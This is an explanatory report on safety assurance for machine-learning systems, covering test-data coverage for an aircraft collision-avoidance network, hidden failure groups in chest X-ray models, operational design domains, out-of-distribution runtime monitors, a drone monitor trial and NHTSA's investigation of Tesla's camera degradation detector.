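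Finally, they checked 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. The data covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.6%, which is unsurprising because nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. The software also lists the missing combinations, so the developer can simulate them until none is left. At 300 independent trials per combination, the reduced grid would need about 23 million samples, a realistic number for a simulator, while the full grid would need 16.6 billion.

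Stefani and colleagues first cut 99.7% of the grid by fixing two inputs, which left 192,000 combinations. They then removed about 60% of those, and say that this second reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination. If the other aircraft can also climb or descend at 3,200 ft/min, the two can close the gap twice as fast, and the limit at ten seconds rises from 633 ft to 1,167 ft. An aircraft descending below another is also unsafe if the one above is descending faster.

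VerticalCAS also uses its previous advice as an input, to avoid telling a pilot to climb and then, a second later, to descend. A test that ignores this input can't show whether the network gives consistent advice.

Excluding aircraft that are moving apart also relies on the network not creating a conflict between them. It could create one by wrongly telling a descending pilot to climb towards the aircraft above. A tester would need some of the excluded encounters to discover this error.

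### Checking the proportions

A grid with no empty bins may still contain far too many examples of one condition. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore compared the share of the data in each bin with a target share. They used two measures:

D = Σ P × log(P/Q)

V = √(χ²/n)

P is the target share of a bin, Q is its share in the data and n is the number of samples. χ² is the sum of the squared differences between the actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. D and V are zero for a perfect match. If the target is half daylight and half dusk but 90% of the images show daylight, D is 0.51 and V is 0.8, and the researchers would fail the data on both measures. Their thresholds are suggestions, since EASA has none.

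The usual χ² test proved useless for such large data sets because it can reject them over tiny errors. Suppose a bin should contain 50% of the data but contains 50.2%. With 1,000 samples, χ² is 0.016, far below the usual cutoff of 3.84. With 2 million samples, it is 32, and the test rejects the data.

Stefani and colleagues checked eight parameters from VerticalCAS and a similar system for turning left or right. To pass, a parameter needed data in every bin and good scores on both measures, D and V. The difference in altitude was one of the four that failed. Its data reached almost 90% of the bins but clustered around zero, while the target was much more spread out. It clearly failed on D, at 1.04, but the researchers rate its V of 0.17 as good.

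They explain that empty bins raise D sharply. But the low V is hard to reconcile with their formula. If half of the encounters in the target and 80% of those in the data were within 500 ft, V would be at least 0.6. Other developers should check the calculation before relying on the ratings.

The targets are also uncertain. Under the method, targets should preferably come from real flights, but in this demonstration the researchers chose them by expert judgement. They acknowledge that aircraft in realistic encounters tend to be at similar altitudes, so the failed result partly reflects an unrealistic target. A developer who chooses both the data and the target could make them match without learning anything about real traffic.

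Checking one parameter at a time also misses gaps in the combinations. Half of a set of runway images could show dusk and half could show wet runways, as intended, without any image showing a wet runway at dusk. The German researchers therefore pair the check with the grid of combinations.

The two checks can conflict, however. A combination that occurs once in a million landings needs 300 samples for the 1% bound, but a representative data set would need 300 million images to include that many. Adding 300 samples to a smaller set would overrepresent the combination. The developer could instead keep separate test sets for rare combinations and average performance, or give the rare samples less weight when calculating the average.

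### What full coverage proves

For VerticalCAS, a complete grid would be strong evidence, because the listed attributes are the network's actual inputs. Two encounters in the same bin differ by at most 30 ft in altitude, 200 ft/min in vertical speed and one second in time, although the network could still behave differently on them.

A camera's attributes only describe the scene, while the model's input is an image with perhaps two million pixels. Images with the same distance, visibility and sunlight can look completely different. One may show a runway in a desert and another a runway beside a motorway of the same width and colour. EASA notes that nobody can list every possible background. Full coverage of the ten attributes is therefore much weaker evidence for the camera than the same percentage is for VerticalCAS, and it is no evidence that the data cover attributes nobody listed.

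Coverage also depends on the size of the bins. With two bins per attribute instead of five, the same images would cover a much larger share of the camera's grid without providing any more evidence. A developer should therefore justify the bins before counting the images in them.

Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, because their method counts a bin as covered if somebody has tried the model there, whether its advice was good or bad. To turn coverage into evidence of competence, the developer has to record the result of each trial and state the failure rate that the trials can rule out.

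A different measure can help test the list itself. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), a paper on route planning for automated vehicles, describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues. One calculates how much of the ODD the recorded driving covers, and the other calculates how much of the recorded driving fits the developer's catalogue of scenarios. An airline could apply something like the second measure to recorded landings. If 5% of them fit none of the developer's categories, the catalogue is incomplete, even if every bin in the grid is full.

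## Whether describable conditions match where a model works

Even if test data cover every combination of listed conditions, a model may still fail on some inputs within a combination, such as images of a runway beside a motorway. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the limits of an operational design domain (ODD) do not always match the limits in the data that matter to the model.

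The same paper gives a reason to expect this. Engineers often turn to machine learning because nobody can write a complete specification of the task. If nobody can specify what makes a patch of pixels a pedestrian, it would be surprising if the exact set of pedestrians the model will recognise could be specified.

### One description, many inputs

An input x, such as a chest X-ray, has a description a(x) in the attributes that the envelope uses, such as "adult, front view, this make of scanner". The envelope D is a set of permitted descriptions, and x is inside if a(x) is in D. Two X-rays with the same description are therefore both inside or both outside. If the model reads one correctly and the other wrongly, no envelope written in these attributes can separate them. The mirror-image drugs that share a fingerprint are an extreme case.

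An envelope is sound only if the model meets the required standard on every relevant group of inputs within each permitted description. A group is relevant if its members have something in common and will turn up again in use, as with patients at the same stage of a disease. The standard can't apply to every possible group, because any imperfect model has zero accuracy on the group made up of its own mistakes.

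Suppose a model has to be right 95% of the time. Of the cases inside its envelope, 95% are of a kind that it handles with 97% accuracy. The other 5% share a feature that nobody has named, and on these its accuracy is 60%. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9515

The maker reports 95.15% accuracy, and the envelope looks justified. In a test of 2,000 cases, the model would make 57 errors on the 1,900 ordinary cases and 40 on the 100 with the unnamed feature, but a reviewer would see only the total of 97. A breakdown by age and sex wouldn't help if the feature is equally common in every group, because each group would score about 95%.

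Developers can create such a gap by optimizing for average performance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example in which developers choose the training settings with the highest overall score, but the resulting model has not learned one traffic sign that is part of the ODD.

### The chest drains

The best-known real case comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses "hidden stratification" to describe data containing unrecognised subsets that may affect a model's performance. The researchers examined a public copy of a well-known model for detecting 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the chest and the lung collapses.

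A radiologist on the team reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. He then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. The table gives the model's AUC for each group, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
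| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 0.87 | Not given |

Doctors had already treated about 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set with a drain, so these cases dominated the overall score. The model was much worse at finding untreated pneumothoraces, which can kill. A natural indication for such a tool, "patients with a suspected pneumothorax", would cover both groups.

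The drains may not explain the whole gap. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is also easier to see, and the team did not ask radiologists to read the same two groups for comparison. In the paper's second case, which involves no misleading object, a model for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. It found only about 90% of the 38 that a radiologist had classed as subtle, the kind doctors need the most help with.

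Later developers could address the problem with drains only because someone had already identified it. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* reports on two systems whose developers excluded every image with a drain, and both had an AUC above 0.94. This suggests that a model can detect a pneumothorax well without a drain as a clue, although the images differed from those in the 2019 study. The results do not cover patients with a drain.

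### Weak groups that the records miss

More recent studies have used software to look for groups of cases where a model performs poorly. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. The dataset recorded 20 attributes, including age, sex and other diseases. The software did not use these attributes, and instead sorted the images into 15 groups by their appearance and the model's predictions. Accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in the weakest. No group based on the recorded attributes had accuracy that low, and the groups the software found did not correspond to age, sex or ethnicity.

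To check the method, the researchers also gave a model a known weakness. They added bright streaks to some X-rays and a hospital tag to others, making both marks more common among patients with the disease so that the model would learn to rely on them. They treated the streaks as a recorded attribute and the tag as an unrecorded one. Comparing the model's performance on X-rays with and without streaks missed the larger gap caused by the tag, but the software found that gap without being told which X-rays had either mark.

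One of the skin-lesion results is less convincing. The software found a group of 738 lesions, 17 of them malignant, on which the model was right only 5% of the time. The model must therefore have called almost every benign lesion in the group malignant. Because malignant lesions are rare in the dataset and the software sorts lesions partly by the model's prediction, it could form a group of mostly false alarms even if the lesions had little else in common.

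Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, describe a weakness that users would find even harder to name. The three researchers, who work at the medical imaging company AZmed, measured how much of each X-ray consisted of coarse patterns and how much of fine ones, then grouped images with similar mixtures. Their model for detecting fluid around the lungs had learned from one American collection, and they tested it on another:

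| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.835 |
| Patients under 20 | 0.863 |
| Patients aged 20 to 60 | 0.832 |
| Patients over 60 | 0.839 |
| Women | 0.856 |
| Men | 0.824 |
| Taken from the front | 0.827 |
| Taken from the back | 0.845 |
| Unusual mixture of coarse and fine patterns | 0.645 |

The researchers could not readily explain such drops by the patients' characteristics or by anything visible in the images. Their paper was still under review. The 0.645 may also rest on few X-rays, because the last group pools leftover clusters of fewer than ten images each. Across nine comparisons on outside data, performance on the unusual images was below average in seven and above average in two. An odd mixture is therefore a reason to check an image, but it doesn't prove the model will fail on it.

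### Equal test scores, different weaknesses

Two models with the same training data, documentation and test score can differ in where they work well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data. These models may behave differently on other data, and the developer cannot use the test score to choose between them.

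Fifty copies of an image classifier differed only in the random seed used in training, a number that sets chance details such as the model's starting values. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of how accurate it would be on damaged ones.

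They found the same effect in ten models for diabetic retinopathy that differed only in their random starting point. The models' scores varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on 3,712 standard test images. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities on each of the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the unfamiliar one.

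A maker can deal with unfamiliar cameras by naming the permitted ones, as the IDx-DR indications do. But performance can also vary within the conditions a label usually describes. In an exploratory comparison of ten models for skin conditions, accuracy on one common skin type varied more than chance would easily explain. All ten could carry the label "all skin types", but it would be more accurate for some than for others. Retraining a model can therefore change where it works, even if the label, data and overall score stay the same.

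### Known and unknown hazards in driving

Some driving failures involve conditions that are easy to name but that the ODD does not treat separately. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes tests in which a pedestrian detector was unreliable for children and in 50% fog. Both conditions were plausible in use, so the researchers counted the misses as real failures rather than as use outside the ODD. The detector was also inconsistent with adults in the baseline test, so it is hard to tell how much the children's size or the fog contributed.

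ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, is a standard for hazards that arise in vehicles even though nothing has broken. It covers risks from "functional insufficiencies", which include gaps in the specification and limits in performance. Ansys' *What is SOTIF* explains that the standard divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are safe and whether they are known. The table applies this division to the hypothetical pedestrian brake whose maker tested it only with dummies in dark clothes.

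| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | It stops for a dummy in dark clothes on a dry road | It works in light rain, where nobody has tested it |
| Hazardous | The maker's tests show that it misses children in fog | It misses people in reflective strips, and no test has included them |

Engineers try to shrink the unknown hazardous area by finding the scenarios in it. The chest drains, in effect, became a known hazard when the radiologist noticed them. Once a hazard is known, the maker can improve the system or restrict its use.

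The search will never find everything, so ISO gives unknown scenarios their own chapter. According to the summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the maker must show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets set criteria, and must monitor the system after release. The standard thus allows a car to go on sale with hazards that nobody has identified, provided they are rare enough. But any estimate of how rare they are is an average over sampled driving, so it has the same weakness as the 95.15%.

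### Adding attributes

The most direct repair is to add the missing attribute to the envelope. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) applies ISO 21448 to a case in which an automated car passes parked vehicles and cannot correctly predict what pedestrians hidden behind them will do. The paper traces the fault to an operational design domain (ODD) that does not specify hidden areas. Adding them to the ODD creates a new requirement that the training data include labelled hidden areas.

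A driver can follow an added condition such as "no parked vehicles beside the lane". But each new attribute multiplies the combinations the developer must test, and a driver cannot keep fifty conditions in mind. An attribute is also of little use if the test data don't contain enough examples of it or software can't recognise it.

Hüger (2026) ran into both difficulties in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*. Hüger asked a language model to suggest conditions in which a detector might miss pedestrians, then shortened the list by hand. Hüger removed pedestrian crossings because simple software could not identify them reliably. Night and glare remained, but only two of the 1,000 available images counted as dark and three as having glare, too few to judge the detector in those conditions.

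The remaining conditions were used to rank images for checking. Of the 200 highest-ranked images, 98.5% contained a missed pedestrian and at least one listed condition, compared with 34.0% of 200 random images. The gap is less impressive than it sounds because only about 37% of all the images had any listed condition, so a random sample was unlikely to score much higher.

The detector, a small general-purpose model, also missed a larger share of pedestrians in the random images (95.5%) than in the highest-ranked ones (87.3%). One likely reason is that several of the tags, including those for small pedestrians and crowds, came from the detector's output. If it detected nobody in an image, the image could not get those tags. Hüger warns that the tags may fail in the same cases as the detector.

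### Finding weak groups and naming them

A developer who doesn't know which attribute is missing can let software search for it. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to do this. In the paper's own method, experts first choose the attributes, for example from an ODD. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then labels every image with these attributes, and a program searches for single attributes and pairs with high error rates. Three rival methods, Spotlight, DOMINO and SVM FD, first group images that a neural network represents similarly and describe the groups afterwards, if at all.

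In a test, a classifier meant to recognise a person in 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces was wrong about 5.6% of them. The table compares the worst group according to the dataset's own labels with the top result from each rival method.

| Source of the group | Photographs | Error rate | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's labels | 2,947 | 69% | Women wearing hats |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | None |
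| DOMINO | 11,726 | 62% | Too general to help |
| SVM FD | 2,642 | 43% | Wearing a hat |

The classifier probably took the hat for the main object, since it often labelled such pictures as an "artifact". Gannamaneni and colleagues' method also identified women in hats, but CLIP's labels were unreliable. CLIP labelled 7,393 photographs as women in hats, more than twice the true number, and the extra photographs lowered the measured error rate to 38%. Correcting for CLIP's mistakes raised the estimate to 61%. A developer who trusted the uncorrected labels would have found the right group but greatly underestimated its error rate.

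Spotlight found a group with a higher error rate, but partly because it takes errors into account when forming groups. When the researchers looked at sample photographs, they struggled to tell what distinguished the top group from any of the three rival methods. Users can follow a manual's warning against using the classifier on women in hats, but not one about 4,050 photographs that only a program can pick out.

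Searching along chosen attributes instead gives results that are easy to read, but it can't find a weakness tied to an attribute nobody chose. *CB-SLICE* (2026) has a similar limit, because it explains errors using concepts that somebody has to supply. A developer can use both kinds of search and ask specialists to interpret the unnamed groups. Specialists can recognise a shared feature such as a chest drain, but probably not a mixture of coarse and fine patterns.

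### Learning the boundary from data

The third remedy does away with written conditions and calculates the boundary from recorded examples. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose such a method. It treats each set of operating conditions, such as an aircraft's speed and altitude, as a point x. Every recorded point inside the ODD gives x a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores combine as

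α(x) = 1 − [1 − α₁(x)] × [1 − α₂(x)] × … × [1 − α_N(x)]

and x is inside if α(x) reaches a threshold. If two recorded flights give a new set of conditions scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and all the others give 0, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The developer sets the threshold with separate examples, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of valid conditions. If a point known to be outside gets too high a score, the method narrows the influence of the recorded points that contribute most until the score is low enough.

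A boundary like this can follow relationships that are hard to write down, such as how a safe landing speed changes with the weather. The same data always produce the same boundary, which helps an auditor. But the boundary shows where the recorded examples of acceptable conditions lie, which is not necessarily where the model gives correct answers. A developer could choose the examples by whether the model succeeded, but the method would still treat two camera images alike if their recorded parameters matched.

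The boundary would have to depend on the pixels to separate those two images. Christensen and colleagues chose not to use neural networks to detect unfamiliar inputs, because such a network would need its own training, safety evidence and even ODD. Some systems use learned detectors in operation, but a detector can judge an image only after the camera has taken it, which is too late for someone deciding whether to set off.

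Users would also find a learned boundary hard to follow without software. A pilot can remember a minimum visibility of 2 km, but not a product of thousands of scores. A planning tool could calculate that product from a weather forecast and display "inside" or "outside". The pilot would then know whether to fly, but not which condition to wait for or whether the answer was wrong.

### When an average is enough

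A maker could reply that users don't need to know about every weak group. D'Amour and colleagues describe a test on held-out data as a kind of contract about a model's overall performance on future cases from the same source. If a hospital's patients remain like those in the test, the model in the earlier example will still be correct about 95% of the time, even if no one can identify the weak 5%. The hospital would make fewer errors with it than with a model that is correct 93% of the time for every kind of patient.

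This argument is good when the mix of cases is stable and all errors do similar harm. For example, a hospital might use the model to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first. If the radiologist soon reads all of them, a mistake in the order usually does little harm.

The average is less useful when the mix changes. If the weak group grows from 5% to 20% of cases, the model's accuracy falls to

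0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.896

The hospital may notice the drop to 89.6% if it checks enough results, but it won't know the cause because it can't count a group that nobody has identified. Some patients may also belong to the weak group permanently because of their anatomy, and they would face a 40% chance of error at every visit.

Some errors also do more harm than others. The chest X-ray model did worst on the patients in most danger. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), which analyses 44 detectors, argues that missing a person directly in front of the car matters more than missing one in a distant crowd, and that the usual scores give only limited information about performance in use.

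Human experts' licences are broad too. A driving licence lets its holder drive past a school at dusk, although no examiner has measured how well that person sees children in poor light. A radiologist's licence covers chest X-rays with and without drains. If society accepts this for people, it may seem unfair to demand a more specific licence for a model.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that human experts put great effort into learning to recognise rare, dangerous and subtle forms of disease, whereas a model trained on a broad label is not specifically trained to do so. A model's blind spots also recur at every hospital that installs the model, while a radiologist's affect only that radiologist's patients.

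These are reasons to expect people to do better, but they are not measurements. To test this, researchers could give radiologists the X-rays from the drain study and compare their accuracy on treated and untreated cases. If it fell as much on untreated cases as the model's did, the model's broad indication would be no less justified than the radiologists' broad licence. If it fell much less, the maker should report the model's accuracy on cases without a drain separately, because a hospital that saw only the overall figure would overestimate it.

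## Detecting at run time that a system has left its envelope

A hospital may know that its X-ray model performs poorly on patients without a chest drain, but it still has to recognise those patients when they arrive. Two kinds of runtime monitor automate such checks. An attribute monitor measures the conditions named in the envelope, such as height or rainfall, and compares them with the permitted limits. An input monitor judges whether the data the model receives, such as a camera image, resemble the training data.

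The two kinds fail in different ways, so a system may need both. EASA's guidance asks developers of aviation systems to monitor both the range and the distribution of a model's inputs.

### Measuring the declared conditions

An attribute monitor begins with the written operational design domain (ODD). Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, describe a tool that turns one into the other. An engineer enters a lower and an upper limit for each attribute, and the software converts each limit into a trigger. For a drone that may fly between 20 and 50 m above the ground, the triggers amount to

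alarm if height < 20 m or height > 50 m

The engineer can also set warning limits inside these, perhaps at 25 and 45 m, so that the pilot has time to react before the drone leaves its ODD.

Comparing a measurement with its limit is trivial, but obtaining the measurement may be harder. Satellite positioning gives a drone's altitude relative to a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, so to find the drone's height above the ground, the software has to subtract the terrain height, which it takes from a map. Other attributes require several readings. For example, one ODD language lets an engineer define light rain by a maximum droplet size and a maximum rate of rainfall, and the drone then needs a source for both numbers.

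If no sensor measures a condition, the trigger has nothing to compare. Torens and colleagues point out that an author can write "cobblestone" in an ODD, but a sensor may not be able to tell cobblestone from concrete. The vehicle could instead check its position against a map of cobbled streets, but the map would be wrong wherever a street had been resurfaced since the last update.

An attribute monitor also ignores any condition that the author left out, such as the snow on the runway in the aviation example.

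### Judging the input itself

An input monitor scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It doesn't need a list of conditions to do this. Most of these monitors, called out-of-distribution detectors, belong to one of four families.

The simplest family uses the model's own output. A classifier calculates a number zₖ for each class and converts these numbers into probabilities:

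pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

One detector raises an alarm when the highest class probability is too low. This works with almost any classifier and adds almost no computation, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores the model gives each class. A two-class model that produces scores of 12 and 10 gives the first class a probability of 88%, and so does one that produces 2 and 0. A variant called the energy score uses log Σ exp(zⱼ), where zⱼ is the raw score for class j. It is 12.1 in the first case and 2.1 in the second, so it can flag an input that gets low scores for every class. Both methods can miss an unfamiliar input that gets a high score for one class and low scores for the rest.

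A second family of detectors measures how far a new image is from the training images by comparing the lists of numbers that the neural network computes from each image before classifying it. These detectors can flag an unfamiliar image even when the classifier is confident, but they can miss differences that the network has learned to ignore. For example, a network that tells lorries from cars may discard colour, so the detector could miss a strong green tint caused by a faulty sensor.

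Detectors in the third family learn which whole images are probable and flag the rest. They tend to rate smooth, simple images as probable, so a blank grey frame from a broken camera may pass. Detectors in the last family are trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They usually do well on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training examples, but their performance on others is less predictable.

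How well these methods work depends heavily on how different the unfamiliar inputs are. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared dozens of them on a classifier trained on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. The best detectors had an AUC of roughly 0.95 when the unfamiliar images were quite unlike the training photographs, such as close-ups of textures. When the images showed new kinds of object that resembled the old ones, the best AUC was only around 0.8. Results fell further when the detectors also had to accept familiar objects in photographs with a different style or some noise. Real departures often look more like these harder tests because much of the input stays familiar, as when a camera still shows a road at dusk.

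The first family can also flag familiar inputs on which the model is likely to be wrong, but only if the model is unsure about them. The other three test only whether an input is unfamiliar. In the chest X-ray study, about a fifth of the pneumothorax cases had no drain, so such images were common enough that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not have flagged them.

### Why no detector can cover everything

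Suppose that familiar inputs follow a distribution P and that outside inputs follow another distribution, Q. If R is the set of inputs that set off the alarm, then

false-alarm rate = P(R)

detection rate = Q(R)

The developer has data from P and can choose R so that the false-alarm rate is 5%, but those data contain no information about Q. Unless R includes every possible input, the detector accepts some inputs, and Q could consist entirely of those, which would make the detection rate zero. More training data would not help, since all of it comes from P.

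Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* No learning algorithm that sees only familiar data can get close to the best possible detector in every case if the outside inputs may follow any distribution, or if they overlap with the familiar ones. This becomes possible under stricter assumptions, for example when the two kinds never overlap, only finitely many inputs are possible and the algorithm can choose from a rich enough set of detectors.

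An engineer could reasonably reply that the worst possible Q is contrived and that dirt on a lens is a far more likely problem, but this reply assumes something about which changes may appear. The engineer can test the detector on dirty lenses and measure how often it works. That result doesn't show much about how well it would detect a failing sensor or a new kind of obstacle. A detection rate therefore means little unless its publisher names the changes used to measure it.

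### A monitor in flight

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) flew both kinds of monitor on a drone at the German Aerospace Center's test site in Cochstedt. The drone stood in for an air taxi, which must not land if anyone is on the landing pad. A neural network searched images from the drone's downward camera for people, and the tests used mannequins in place of people.

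The network's ODD was narrower than that of the aircraft:

| Attribute | Aircraft | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Place | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield |

Height matters because people look too small from high up and too large from low down. The zones kept the drone above a plain concrete background, so checking its position took the place of checking the background.

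The input monitor compared each image with the training images on four properties: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the grey levels are) and the share of pixels on an edge. In the design, a safety switch treats the network's output as trustworthy only if neither monitor flags a problem.

The team made twelve flights in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images. They picked 587 at random, marked the 684 objects in them by hand, and calculated the network's precision (the share of its detections that were correct) and recall (the share of marked objects that it found). A detection counted as correct if the area shared by its box and the true box was at least half of the area they covered together.

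| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those within the limits on height, speed and camera angle | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The declared limits clearly separated the conditions in which the network worked well from those in which it worked badly. However, the team calculated the second row afterwards by leaving out images, and the monitor was not connected to the autopilot. Six of the twelve flights also broke a limit on purpose, one at 80 m and two with the camera tilted by 45°, so an air taxi that rarely leaves its operational design domain (ODD) would gain much less from the monitor.

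The scores also pool all the limits, so they don't show whether each one was needed. The team set the limits from the available training data and engineering judgement, and the network may work well at 12 m/s.

Even inside the limits, the network missed 13% of the marked objects. It can process up to 15 images a second, which gives a hovering drone many chances to find someone, but a person the network misses in one image may be just as hard to find in the next. Because the ODD starts at 20 m, the last part of every landing falls outside it. If someone walks onto the pad then, the aircraft needs another way to find them.

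On the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so every declared attribute was within its limits and an attribute monitor had no violation to detect. Brightness, saturation and entropy were also much the same as on other flights. Only the edge measure changed. It never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would have perfectly separated the images taken with the tape from those taken without it.

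The team chose the four properties after interviewing experts on machine perception. If the experts had left out edges, neither monitor would have detected the blur.

### Most alarms can be false

Half of the test flights were outside the ODD, but departures may be rare in ordinary use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are outside the envelope, and a monitor catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. Researchers often set a detector's threshold to give this 5% false-alarm rate when they compare methods.

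| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Inside the envelope | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or 15%. In general, if π is the share of inputs outside, s the share of those that the monitor catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

If 10% of the inputs were outside the envelope, 67% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A developer who tests a monitor on equal numbers of inputs from inside and outside the envelope will therefore see a much higher share of correct alarms than its users will.

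The absence of an alarm is more informative. Only 10 of the 9,415 inputs that raise no alarm are outside the envelope, about 0.1%, compared with 1% of all inputs. But those 10 are the dangerous ones, because the missing alarm gives the user an extra reason to trust the output.

The developer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more inputs outside the envelope. If a stricter setting lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 60%, the monitor would raise 159 alarms instead of 585, but miss 40 of the 100 outside inputs instead of 10. The better setting depends on how much work or disruption an alarm causes. A toxicologist can check 585 flagged chemicals over a few months. A camera that takes 15 images a second produces 10,000 in about 11 minutes, so at the original setting a pilot would get a false alarm roughly every 1.3 seconds.

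A video monitor can wait to raise an alarm until it has flagged several images in a row. This removes brief false alarms, but not those caused by a shadow that stays in view, and it also delays real alarms. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 m during a one-second wait to confirm that its cameras' view is impaired.

### Tesla's degradation detector

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must always supervise it. It perceives the road with cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, software that is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

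The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating this detector in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. The conditions of concern include glare and airborne dust. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

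Tesla began to develop an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents" if the cars had already had it. This implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. Even in the three, a warning might not have prevented the crash.

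The nine crashes don't give a failure rate, because investigators started from crashes and can't tell how often the detector warned a driver in time and no crash followed. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting.

The failures may occur because the detector shares its sensors with the system it monitors. Low sun that hides a stopped car from the driving software also spoils the images the detector has to judge. In the German test, by contrast, height and speed came from instruments that a dirty lens could not affect. Radar would give the driving system's detector an independent reading, since it can measure the distance to a car through glare.

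NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, asks for much of what an outsider would need to judge the detector:

- which visibility conditions it cannot recognise
- how long it takes to recognise the others, and how long after that the driver gets an alert
- how many correct alarms, false alarms and misses it produced in tests, and at what threshold
- whether changes meant to reduce false detections and needless braking led it to miss more real hazards.

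The last item is the trade-off in the base-rate example. The letter also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying but real warnings easier to miss.

If a maker declares no limit on visibility, drivers can't know when to expect an alert, and nobody outside the company can judge whether an alert came too late by the maker's own standard. The letter quotes Tesla's statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether these and other claims are accurate. Tesla has also said that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the effect of glare, and NHTSA has asked for the tests behind that claim.

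The investigation, now numbered EA26002, entered its second phase, an engineering analysis, on 18 March 2026. According to NHTSA, it covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and will examine six more recent incidents. When this phase began, the agency did not know when Tesla had released the updated detector or which cars had it. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over ‘Full-Self Driving’* (2026) reports that Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. The July letter gave Tesla until 12 August to reply.

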